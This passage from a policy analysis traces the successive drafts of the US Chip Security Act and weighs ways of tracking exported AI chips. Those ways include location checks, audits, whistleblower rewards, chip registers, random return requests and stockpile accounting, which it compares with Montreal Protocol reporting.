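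As Huizenga introduced it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the secretary of commerce 180 days to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on every covered chip exported, re-exported between foreign countries, or transferred within one. A reseller in Malaysia would therefore have had to meet the requirement too. The bill left the choice of technique to the department, which could require only what was "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law.

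Companies with an export licence would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was not at the location stated on its licence, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with.

Commerce would then have had a year to study what other mechanisms chips should have. Its list went well beyond location and included workload verification, which means checking what kind of computing a chip is doing. It also included ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could mean slowing them down or disabling them. If the department judged any of these mechanisms appropriate, it would have had two more years to require them.

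### Audits become an alternative

Drafters had rewritten much of this by 15 July 2025, the date on a substitute text also called *Chip Security Act* (2025). The substitute listed the kinds of mechanism that would count:

1. periodic audits or inventories at the end user's approved site;
2. periodic certifications by an American company or its subsidiary that all the chips are accounted for, if the secretary accepts that the company keeps secure control of them;
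3. ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
4. anything else that the secretary decides can verify a chip's location "with significant confidence".

The first version would have had exporters "outfit" a chip with a mechanism. Under the substitute it was enough for a mechanism to "secure" the chip, and a visit to the building qualified. A chip with no means of proving where it was could therefore comply. The second option suits the big American cloud companies, which mostly keep the chips they buy and run their own data centres abroad. It is also the weakest check of the four, because the evidence comes from the company that owns the chips. (Later versions call these certifications "attestations", but they are statements by a company and have nothing to do with a chip's secret key.)

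The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a further revision by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from Representative Huizenga's office. The revision would make the Commerce Department require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern", as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). In June, Huizenga rewrote the bill again as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. His text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), defines a destination of concern as a country under an American arms embargo, or any other country the secretary chooses.

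| | May 2025 | July 2025 draft | March 2026, as passed by committee | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Location verification on every covered chip | Location verification, which may be an audit | A mechanism that can verify whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, so far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
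| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information about a wrong place, wrong user or tampering | The same | Commerce must require reports when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Commerce may require such reports |
| Further mechanisms | Study within one year; Commerce must then require any it finds appropriate | Study within two years; Commerce must require them | Study within two years; Commerce may require them | The same as March |

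The March version would require a less precise location check. Under the May 2025 text, an exporter would have had to report a chip licensed for Malaysia that turned up in Thailand. Under the later texts, the mechanism has to show only that the chip is not in China or another destination of concern. That is a real loss for anyone tracking chips, since smuggled goods often pass through a second country. But signal delays can show that a chip is outside those destinations, even where they can't tell Malaysia from Indonesia.

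### Qualifying phrases

The words "to the maximum extent practicable" in the March text would allow Commerce to accept a method that detects only some diverted chips, if it concluded that nothing better was practicable. The text also keeps the older condition that techniques be "feasible and appropriate". An exporter who wants a cheaper method could cite both.

The June amendment replaces "to the maximum extent practicable" with "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that Commerce sends to Congress. Commerce would write those recommendations within 210 days of the bill becoming law. The mechanisms it recommends would have to detect smuggling effectively and be technically feasible, cost-effective and compatible with American technological leadership. If the department concluded that company certifications best balanced these requirements, certifications would satisfy the law.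 Commerce could also set different rules for different regions and companies, for example by requiring pings in Malaysia and certifications in Japan.

Such a decision would be hard to challenge in court, because the amendment applies a section of the 2018 export control law that exempts BIS's decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. This would hinder industry lawsuits against strict rules as much as campaigners' lawsuits against lax ones.

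### What BIS would hear about

Under the May 2025 text, licence holders had to report only what they learned, which gave careless or complicit exporters a reason not to look. The committee's March 2026 version improves on this by requiring a company to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Since a smuggled chip will usually stop responding, this rule would make the most likely warning sign reportable.

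The June amendment weakens the rule by making the reporting requirement optional. Commerce's final regulation "may include" the requirement, where the March text has "includes". Commerce could therefore order companies to check their chips and never learn which checks had failed.

The March and June triggers also don't cover chips that reach the wrong user without going near a destination of concern. For example, a Malaysian company licensed to use chips itself might sell them to another firm in Malaysia. The original bill would have required the exporter to report this.

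### The chips and companies covered

The bill covers the advanced computing chips that BIS controls under classification number 3A090 and the computers containing them, which it controls under 4A090. Every version also covers some products that BIS lists elsewhere but that are powerful enough to fall under the AI chip rules. The July 2025 substitute let the secretary limit the bill to products marketed for AI data centres. The June amendment requires that limit and also excludes ordinary central processors and the chips that route traffic in network switches. A gaming card that can run AI models would be exempt if its maker does not design or market it for data centres.

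Since July 2025, the drafts have also exempted companies that only manufacture chips to someone else's design, so Nvidia would have to comply but TSMC would not.

Commerce's power to demand information is broader. In the June amendment it covers anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting a covered chip that goes abroad, whether or not the company holds a licence. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate of the committee's text, found that this would be a new legal duty for firms without licences, but would cost them little because they would already have the information.

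### The clause on kill switches

Nvidia's campaign against "kill switches" influenced the bill. Since July 2025 the drafts have included a provision that nothing in the bill directs the secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing means making a chip work only inside a set area.) The June 2026 version drops the study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips, which ran counter to this provision, and also drops workload verification.

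The passage means that the Chip Security Act cannot be read as obliging Commerce to demand a kill switch, but it does not ban Commerce from demanding one. A neighbouring line in the June amendment preserves all of Commerce's powers under other laws, and BIS can already attach conditions to export licences.

The June amendment likewise does not require the secretary to mandate a location mechanism that needs physical changes to a chip, but it does not forbid this either. Commerce could order stronger hardware protection for the secret keys on which a chip's answers depend, but it would not have to.

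### The defence bill and the position on 5 December 2026

Few export control bills pass on their own, so sponsors try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga first drafted an amendment to attach the Chip Security Act to the NDAA in August 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025), but the act did not become law that year.

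The second attempt has gone further. In July 2026 Senator Banks's office carried a report, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), that the Senate's package of agreed changes to the defence bill would include the Chip Security Act and two related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. China objected at once, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Three US conservative groups, including American Compass, wrote to House leaders in favour of keeping chip export provisions in the final bill.

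Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one negotiators needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three measures in the final defence bill. Negotiators were expected to publish the bill within days.

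As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act is still a bill. Both chambers have to pass the defence bill that is to contain it, and the president has to sign it. The measure could still be dropped, since in 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove a different chip measure, the GAIN AI Act. The final wording also matters, because the March and June versions differ on whether BIS would have to be told about chips that stop responding.

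### What supporters say and what the text requires

When the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill, committee chair Brian Mast said that if the United States is going to export advanced chips, it needs confidence that they do not reach the Chinese military. The sponsors also present the bill as good for trade. The original text includes the hope that better security will let more countries receive larger shipments with less paperwork. The June amendment asks Commerce to recommend where it could relax controls for chips that have a mechanism, though any relaxation would be at Commerce's discretion.

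Some supporters describe a stronger bill than the one that exists. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, praised the bill for "implementing location verification". In announcing the 42 to 0 vote, Huizenga said chip manufacturers would have to implement technical security measures. But by then Commerce could satisfy the bill with audits or company certifications. In December Senator Elizabeth Warren said that any chip leaving the United States should carry a tag showing its destination country. None of the later versions would require such a tag.

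Huizenga said the bill had benefited from industry feedback and the administration's technical help. That input may explain the changes better than any argument about security, and may also explain the unanimous vote.

### Whether the checks are feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". This was a fair complaint about the first version of the bill, which would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location service for every exported AI chip. In May 2025, no chipmaker offered such a service to its customers.

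The argument that chip tracking is impossible has much less force now. Developers have since shown that an H100 can take part in timed location checks. On 12 November 2026, Newsroom America summarised a report in *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia had privately told Foster the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible. Foster co-wrote the bill, so he is not a neutral witness. But 18 days later Nvidia announced that cloud companies abroad would have to use its tracking software, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought tracking impossible.

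The "untested" objection is still partly true. Nobody has run location checks on a large fleet of chips whose owners wanted the checks to fail, and an Nvidia engineer could honestly call the software feasible without promising that it would defeat a smuggler. But the objection hardly applies to the committee's version, because inspectors have audited warehouses for decades.

### Deadlines, audits and staff

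Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal expertise, objects that it requires audits only to be "periodic". She wants random or very short-notice visits as well as scheduled ones, as in nuclear inspections, because an operator who knows when auditors are coming can move or borrow chips. "Periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, and Commerce could require them by regulation. But the allegations in the Super Micro case show why the bill itself should require them. Prosecutors say the conspirators had enough warning before both 2025 inspections to prepare substitutes for the missing servers.

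She also thinks the deadlines are too long. Suppose the president signs the bill at the end of December 2026. Under the June version, the steps would fall due as follows:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Commerce's recommendations to Congress | Late July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | Late September 2027 |
| Final rule, with mechanisms required on exports | End of December 2027 |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | End of December 2028 |
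| Stronger mechanisms required, if Commerce wants them | End of December 2030 |

The May 2025 text would have required the first mechanisms by the end of June 2027. Six months matter in this market because, if sales keep growing at the 2.5-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI estimates, about 60 per cent of the computing power sold in 2027 will be sold in the second half of the year. These dates are upper limits, as Rehman notes, so Commerce could move faster. The industry would reply that a rushed mechanism might be insecure.

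The Congressional Budget Office expects the committee's version of the bill to require ten more employees at BIS, at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and draft reports to Congress. The CBO does not list following up failed checks among their tasks. If a million chips were checked every week and 1 per cent of those that had not been diverted failed to respond, each of the ten employees would have about 125 servers a week to investigate.

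### Rewards for people who report smuggling

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would set up a programme at BIS to reward whistleblowers who report breaches of export controls. The Senate passed it in May 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has also approved it, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*.

Several of the known cases began with tips, which supports the idea. A warehouse worker can notice someone changing the labels on a pallet of servers even when the chips inside have no power and cannot respond to a ping. A reward, and an office required to consider reports, would also help employees like Super Micro's compliance staff, whom senior colleagues allegedly overruled. After the CFC-11 affair, China's HCFC-22 producers offered cash for tips about illegal factories.

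An insider's report is also an independent check, unlike a company's certification, but investigators cannot schedule it. After a year with few reports, they cannot tell whether smuggling has fallen or smugglers have become better at choosing staff who will not report them. The programme would produce cases, and perhaps more prosecutions, but it could not support an estimate of how many chips have gone missing.

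### Chips that stay put and users who do not

The Chip Security Act, like the export law it builds on, covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A company in Hangzhou can rent a thousand chips in Johor over the internet without any of these taking place. The chips would reply to a landmark server in Singapore within a few milliseconds, which would show that they are nearby, but not whether a Malaysian hospital or a Chinese AI lab is using them.

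The Remote Access Security Act would extend the 2018 export control law to foreign customers who use controlled chips remotely. It could cover chips in Virginia, which were never exported, as well as chips in Johor. BIS's November 2026 rule already restricts some remote use, but it does so through the chips' licences and relies on the agency's reading of its powers over goods. A statute would be harder for a later administration or a court to undo. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act also has language, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, on Chinese companies' access to chips in overseas data centres. Congress may therefore settle part of the remote-access question in the defence bill.

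Enforcing either measure would require evidence that a location check doesn't provide. The operator knows who opened the account, who pays and how many chips each customer uses, although a customer can sign up through a subsidiary in a third country. Even honest operators see only their own customers. The November rule applies at about 570 chips of the kind that BIS considers for sale to China. A Chinese lab could rent 500 from each of four unrelated operators, for a total of 2,000, without reaching the threshold at any of them. Detecting this would require combining the four companies' records, which they have no duty to share with each other.

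One idea in the May 2025 version of the Chip Security Act that might have helped was to study workload verification. If a chip could report that it was training a large model, a regulator could at least ask the operator who the model was for. The June amendment calls for Commerce to look for ways to tell whether a chip has been illegally "diverted or accessed", but the requirement that follows covers only diversion.

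### What would remain uncounted

The main gap is chips already abroad. Commerce would require mechanisms only when someone exports or transfers a chip, so a chip that a Malaysian data centre received in 2025 would be exempt until its owner sold it and reported the sale. By a rough estimate from Epoch AI's figures, about 9 million H100-equivalents will be outside both the United States and China at the end of 2026. At the present rate of growth, there could be more than 20 million by the time the requirement had to start.

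The June amendment would also explicitly exempt chips inside the United States, which has received nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. This exemption also matters for smuggling. A buyer could claim to want chips for use in Texas, receive them without a security mechanism, and then export them under a false label without asking for one to be added. Defendants in the Operation Gatekeeper case allegedly shipped Nvidia chips from American warehouses under false descriptions.

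American law does not apply to the processors that Huawei and Cambricon design and sell in China. The June amendment would require Commerce to assess each year how competitive foreign chips are. To do that, officials would have to estimate Chinese output from outside, as Epoch AI and the banks do now. If foreign chips became plentiful enough, Commerce could waive the whole Act after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative explanation.

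Under every version of the bill, Commerce "may" keep a record of the location and current end user of each covered chip, but does not have to. With such a record, officials could count the recent American chips in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory, partly because it might one day help to verify a treaty. Commerce would not have to publish any totals from it, and the required reports to Congress concern the mechanisms, their costs and their weaknesses.

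Even a complete record would differ from Article 7 data, which governments report. Commerce would get its figures from the companies that make, sell and hold the chips. The governments of the countries where the chips are located would not have to report anything. None of the bills would require any government, including the US government, to declare how many AI chips it has.

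## A register of chips, national or shared between states

A chip register is the proposal for tracking AI chips that most resembles ozone reporting. It would be a central record of every chip's serial number, owner and location. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) outlined an international register in which manufacturers would put a unique identifier on each chip and everyone who makes, sells or resells chips would report transfers. The idea has since become standard. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways of verifying them, and seven included a register of chip locations.

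### From the factory to the data centre

New chips are relatively easy to register. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced AI chips. They propose that every owner register its chips and their location, and that the entry be updated with each sale. They think a regulator could set this up in less than a year.

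For example, when an H200 leaves the packaging line, the manufacturer opens an entry with its serial number and model. Nvidia sells the chip to a server builder, which adds the server's number because later buyers will trade the whole machine. The server then passes through a distributor and a reseller to a data centre in Johor. If each seller reports the departure and each buyer reports the arrival, the register holds mirror data for every sale. This avoids most of the confusion in comparisons of refrigerant trade, because nobody has to choose a customs code and a chip at sea on 31 December has one entry rather than two in different years. Any mismatch can be traced to a specific chip and two named companies.

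Matching reports still don't prove that a chip arrived. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are right, the buyer was working with insiders at the seller, so their reports would have matched. A company can also move chips between its own buildings, and then there is no second company to report the transfer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes a similar limit to comparisons with financial regulation, which works through banks, because a company using computers on its own premises needs no intermediary.

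*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes building the register from export licences. A seller's application would identify the chips, the recipient and any intended transfer. Companies with a good track record could be exempt if they reported every resale or relocation. Officials would also verify the disposal of dead chips, since an owner could declare a chip broken and then sell it. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further and would count a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

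### Who would keep it

Avellar and Grunewald would have BIS keep the register, so it could compare exporters' reports and look for patterns of diversion. They would like the register to include re-exports from third countries, but doubt that every foreign government and reseller would cooperate. A BIS register might therefore have detailed records of a chip's first foreign owner but incomplete records of later ones, and smuggling tends to happen after the first sale.

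The United States could share the work with its allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting with serial numbers and a common register, then adding random audits, then features on the chips themselves, and finally extending the system to support an international agency. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would matter more than their size suggests, because the chip factories and the companies that make their equipment are there.

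An international body could also run the register from the start. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a tamper-resistant database of serial numbers, past owners, declared uses and transfers. The paper warns that without routine, credible checks, such a system could become merely symbolic.

### Chips sold before the register starts

A register that opened tomorrow would be missing tens of millions of existing chips. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would give each member 120 days to find and list every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would also have to move these clusters to sites they declare to the treaty's technical body. Smaller groups of chips could stay where they are.

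Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, say that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and they expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. This is too optimistic, because "traced" here means that Epoch has estimated how many chips a company holds, largely from sales figures. The 20.2 million also appears to be Epoch's total in H100-equivalents, not a count of devices. Nobody outside Microsoft or Meta could use these figures to fill in even one entry in a register.

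Large data centres are hard to leave out of a register because other countries can see them by satellite. The evidence does not extend to small ones, although Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that classifies buildings in satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. At 1,000 H100s the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

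The treaty's threshold of 16 H100s is therefore far below what a foreign government could detect from outside. Scher and colleagues admit that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. They propose relying on local authorities, who can demand sales records and question technicians, with foreign inspectors watching. This could work well in a country that wants to find its chips, but if a government is hiding them, the local authorities doing the search would answer to that government.

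If installed computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold before the register starts would make up 38 per cent of the total after one year and 15 per cent after two. But their number would not fall, and a hidden cluster of them would be as capable as before.

### Calling in a chip

A register also allows a cheap test that Avellar and Grunewald call a random return request. BIS would draw a serial number at random and order the owner to deliver that chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff would check the chip against the register and send it back. A late or missing chip would trigger an investigation.

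Owners would have to use an established courier, which would make it harder to send the chip from somewhere else unnoticed. A smuggler might still fly one chip back from Shenzhen in time, but would struggle to retrieve dozens from customers who had paid for them. Staff would also have to recognise fakes, including a different chip carrying the right label, and the surest way to check would be attestation.

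A simple formula gives the number of requests needed:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(sample size)

If a tenth of a buyer's chips are missing, each random request has a 90 per cent chance of picking a chip that is still there. The chance that two requests both do so is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, and the chance that 44 all do so is just under 1 per cent. So 44 requests have a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip.

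| Share of chips missing | Requests for a 95% chance of detection | Requests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of requests needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet unless the fleet is small, so 44 requests work as well for a million chips as for ten thousand. The burden on owners, however, does vary with fleet size. Avellar and Grunewald argue that returns would add little to normal maintenance, citing a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a buyer with 100,000 chips already replaces 450 a year, about as many as the 459 requests that would reveal a 1 per cent loss. A buyer with 2,000 chips replaces nine, so even 44 requests would be about five times as many. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could lend spare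 chips to fill the gaps.

Honest owners would fail some of these requests, just as they would miss some pings. If 1 per cent of a buyer's chips are in China and another 1 per cent miss the deadline for innocent reasons, such as a public holiday, BIS should expect about five failures of each kind among 459 requests. The innocent failures would be easier to clear if the owner produced the chips a few days late than if the chips were never produced.

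BIS also can't draw a number that is not on the register. Avellar and Grunewald would at first limit the scheme to a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, because each American post would need secure storage and trained staff.

### A yearly balance of chips

A register could also supply a national account like the ozone one. Since chips last for years, the account would have to cover the stock as well as the year's trade:

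Closing stock = opening stock + made + imported − exported − scrapped

Suppose an invented country makes, buys, sells and scraps the same number of chips every year, and smugglers also take 10,000 chips out each year without a record:

| Thousands of chips | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock on paper | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1,700 |
| Made | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Imported | 500 | 500 | 500 |
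| Exported | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Scrapped | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Closing stock on paper | 1,350 | 1,700 | 2,050 |
| Closing stock in reality | 1,340 | 1,680 | 2,020 |
| Missing | 10 | 20 | 30 |

In an ozone account, the same mistake would make each year's consumption figure wrong by 10,000 units, but the error would not carry over to the next year. In the chip account, each closing stock becomes the next opening stock, so the error grows by 10,000 a year. Accidental counting errors grow more slowly, because some are too high and others too low, while smuggling always shifts the figure in the same direction. If the accidental errors are independent and about equally large each year, their typical total after four years is only twice that of a single year.

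The remedy is a physical count, and a register lets inspectors check a sample instead of every chip. At the end of year 1, when 0.74 per cent of the registered chips are missing, asking to see 459 chosen at random across the country would give inspectors a 97 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip. Ozone officials have no such test, because nobody can ask to see a particular kilogram of refrigerant.

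Sampling would not correct a false opening stock. If the government hid 100,000 chips when the register began, every later balance would be 100,000 too low, and inspectors would still find every chip they asked for where the register listed it.

### What states would declare to each other

Scher and colleagues propose the register closest to Article 7 reporting. Members would submit a register of their clusters, with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and update it every 90 days, whereas ozone parties report once a year. Members would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, even within the country, and wait for approval. The sending and receiving governments would both take part in moves across borders. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and production would stop at any factory they could not monitor.

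The treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. It would ban the largest training runs, so inspectors would also have to monitor how the chips were used.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concentrate on that part. States would declare what they use large numbers of chips for, including the models, data and code. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of catching a false declaration:

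- security features built into the chips, which would log what the chips run;
- devices that record samples of the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

To find undeclared chips, they would also check the owners and locations of a random sample from manufacture to destruction.

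Whistleblowing, interviews and spying need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. The technical methods need years of development, and precise monitoring could require millions of recording devices or sensors, one for every chip. Inspectors would also have little reason to trust data from chips made by a rival country's companies, such as Huawei for an American inspector or Nvidia for a Chinese one.

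| Proposal | What would be declared | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Sellers declare chips, recipients and resales to their own government | Site visits, tamper-evident cameras, satellite images |
| Scher and Thiergart | States declare data centres with AI chips and the number in each | Inspection of a random sample, cameras, intelligence |
| Scher and colleagues | States declare every cluster above 16 H100s by serial number and place | Foreign inspectors on site, surprise inspections, intelligence |
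| Baker and colleagues | States declare how they use large numbers of chips | The six methods, plus sampling of chips' histories |

The proposals from 2026 mostly deal with chips missing from declarations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on how chips are used are limited by the share of the world's chips that inspectors monitor. Running a trained model takes relatively few chips, so for some purposes inspectors would need to cover nearly all clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise conclude that hidden chips are the most likely point of failure.

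AMC Insights (2026) proposes a new inspectorate modelled on the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. A monitoring network would draw on power-grid data, semiconductor export figures, cloud usage patterns and data that companies volunteer. These sources would help catch a company deceiving its own government, but they would be weaker evidence against a government, which may control its grid operator and certainly controls its customs service.

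### Whether governments would take part

Countries in the ozone treaty had good reasons to report. Those outside it risked losing their suppliers, poorer members received aid, and a government that admitted exceeding its limits usually got help.

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues copies the trade incentive. Members could normally buy chips from one another, while sales to outsiders would face a presumption of refusal. This would give China a real incentive to join, because it would gain legal access to chips it can't now buy under American rules. The American register that BIS might keep would offer China nothing, and its main purpose would be to stop chips from reaching China.

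In exchange for access, China would have to disclose how many chips it makes. Outside estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 run from 200,000 to 805,000 processors, so a truthful declaration would give Washington a figure its analysts have failed to work out. However, any false figure within that range would look plausible. Access will also become a weaker inducement as Chinese factories improve.

According to *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, Xi Jinping called for a global system of AI governance in July 2026, while the current American administration prefers light regulation and American leadership. The United States would have by far the most chips to declare. The essay argues that joining is not enough, because developers must also gain more from following the rules than from secretly breaking them.

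Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand import their chips, as most ozone parties imported their CFCs, and would benefit a lot from easier licences. Malaysia already requires permits for re-exports and has seized shipments. But honest reporting could hurt these countries. Mali reported four times its HFC limit and remained in good standing under the ozone regime, whereas if Malaysia reported that 50,000 chips had gone on to China, Washington might tighten licences for Malaysia, as BIS has threatened to do to countries that tolerate evasion. Reselling countries would have little reason to report candidly without something like the ozone regime's leniency, which American politicians would find hard to defend.

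Secrecy is a stronger objection for chips than it was for refrigerants. The Ozone Secretariat hides a lone producer's output by publishing figures for groups of chemicals. A chip register could hardly give its inspectors only grouped figures, because they need to know which building holds the chips. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that concern about proprietary information led to the rejection of a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention.

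Rival states could also use the list of buildings to choose targets. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage rival AI projects that frighten them, and Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips at declared sites because the chips would be easier to disable there. A defence ministry would see both points as reasons to stay out of the register.

Concerns about secrecy have partial answers. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange the locations of their strategic weapons under the 1991 START I treaty, and kept the exchange classified. Scher and colleagues would allow fewer foreign visits and more automatic monitoring at sensitive sites, but concede that unequal treatment might look unfair. Governments could accept such terms if they feared an unmonitored rival more than inspections of their own sites.

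Even a national register raises questions of sovereignty. A Malaysian company that had bought its chips legally would have to hand one over at an American embassy on a day's notice, under a law Malaysians had no vote on. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such obstacles out of their analysis but acknowledge that these may stop a scheme before any technical limit does.

### Comparisons with the Montreal Protocol

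Writers on AI agreements often mention the Montreal Protocol but seldom discuss how compliance was checked. Scher and colleagues propose the register that most resembles the Protocol's Article 7 reporting. They cite the Protocol as a precedent for domestic law, because Congress amended the Clean Air Act to implement it, but they draw on arms control for declarations and inspections. Arms control is the better model for their proposal, since Article 7 gives nobody the right to enter a factory.

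In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a treaty proposal, the speaker lists the Montreal Protocol with the nuclear, biological and chemical treaties. He says the list shows only that governments have done similar things before, not that such a treaty would be normal or easy. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which examines how states leave treaties, finds that none has withdrawn from the Protocol. This shows that membership suited them, but not that the figures they reported were accurate.

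*From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on cooling the climate by spraying particles into the stratosphere, attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its limits on production and consumption. It argues that states can measure these directly, whereas the thickness of the ozone layer would have been open to dispute. By that reasoning, chips are a good subject for a treaty because they are even easier to count than chemicals. But under the Protocol governments report their own production and consumption, and only air measurements exposed the unreported CFC-11.

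*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Protocol's success to scientific consensus, available substitutes and help for poorer countries, and adds that AI moves faster and involves more competition. Substitutes also affect the temptation to cheat. Chinese foam makers went back to CFC-11 when the replacement became expensive. A company that wants to train a large AI model has no cheap replacement for advanced chips, so it would be tempted to cheat even without a temporary rise in prices.
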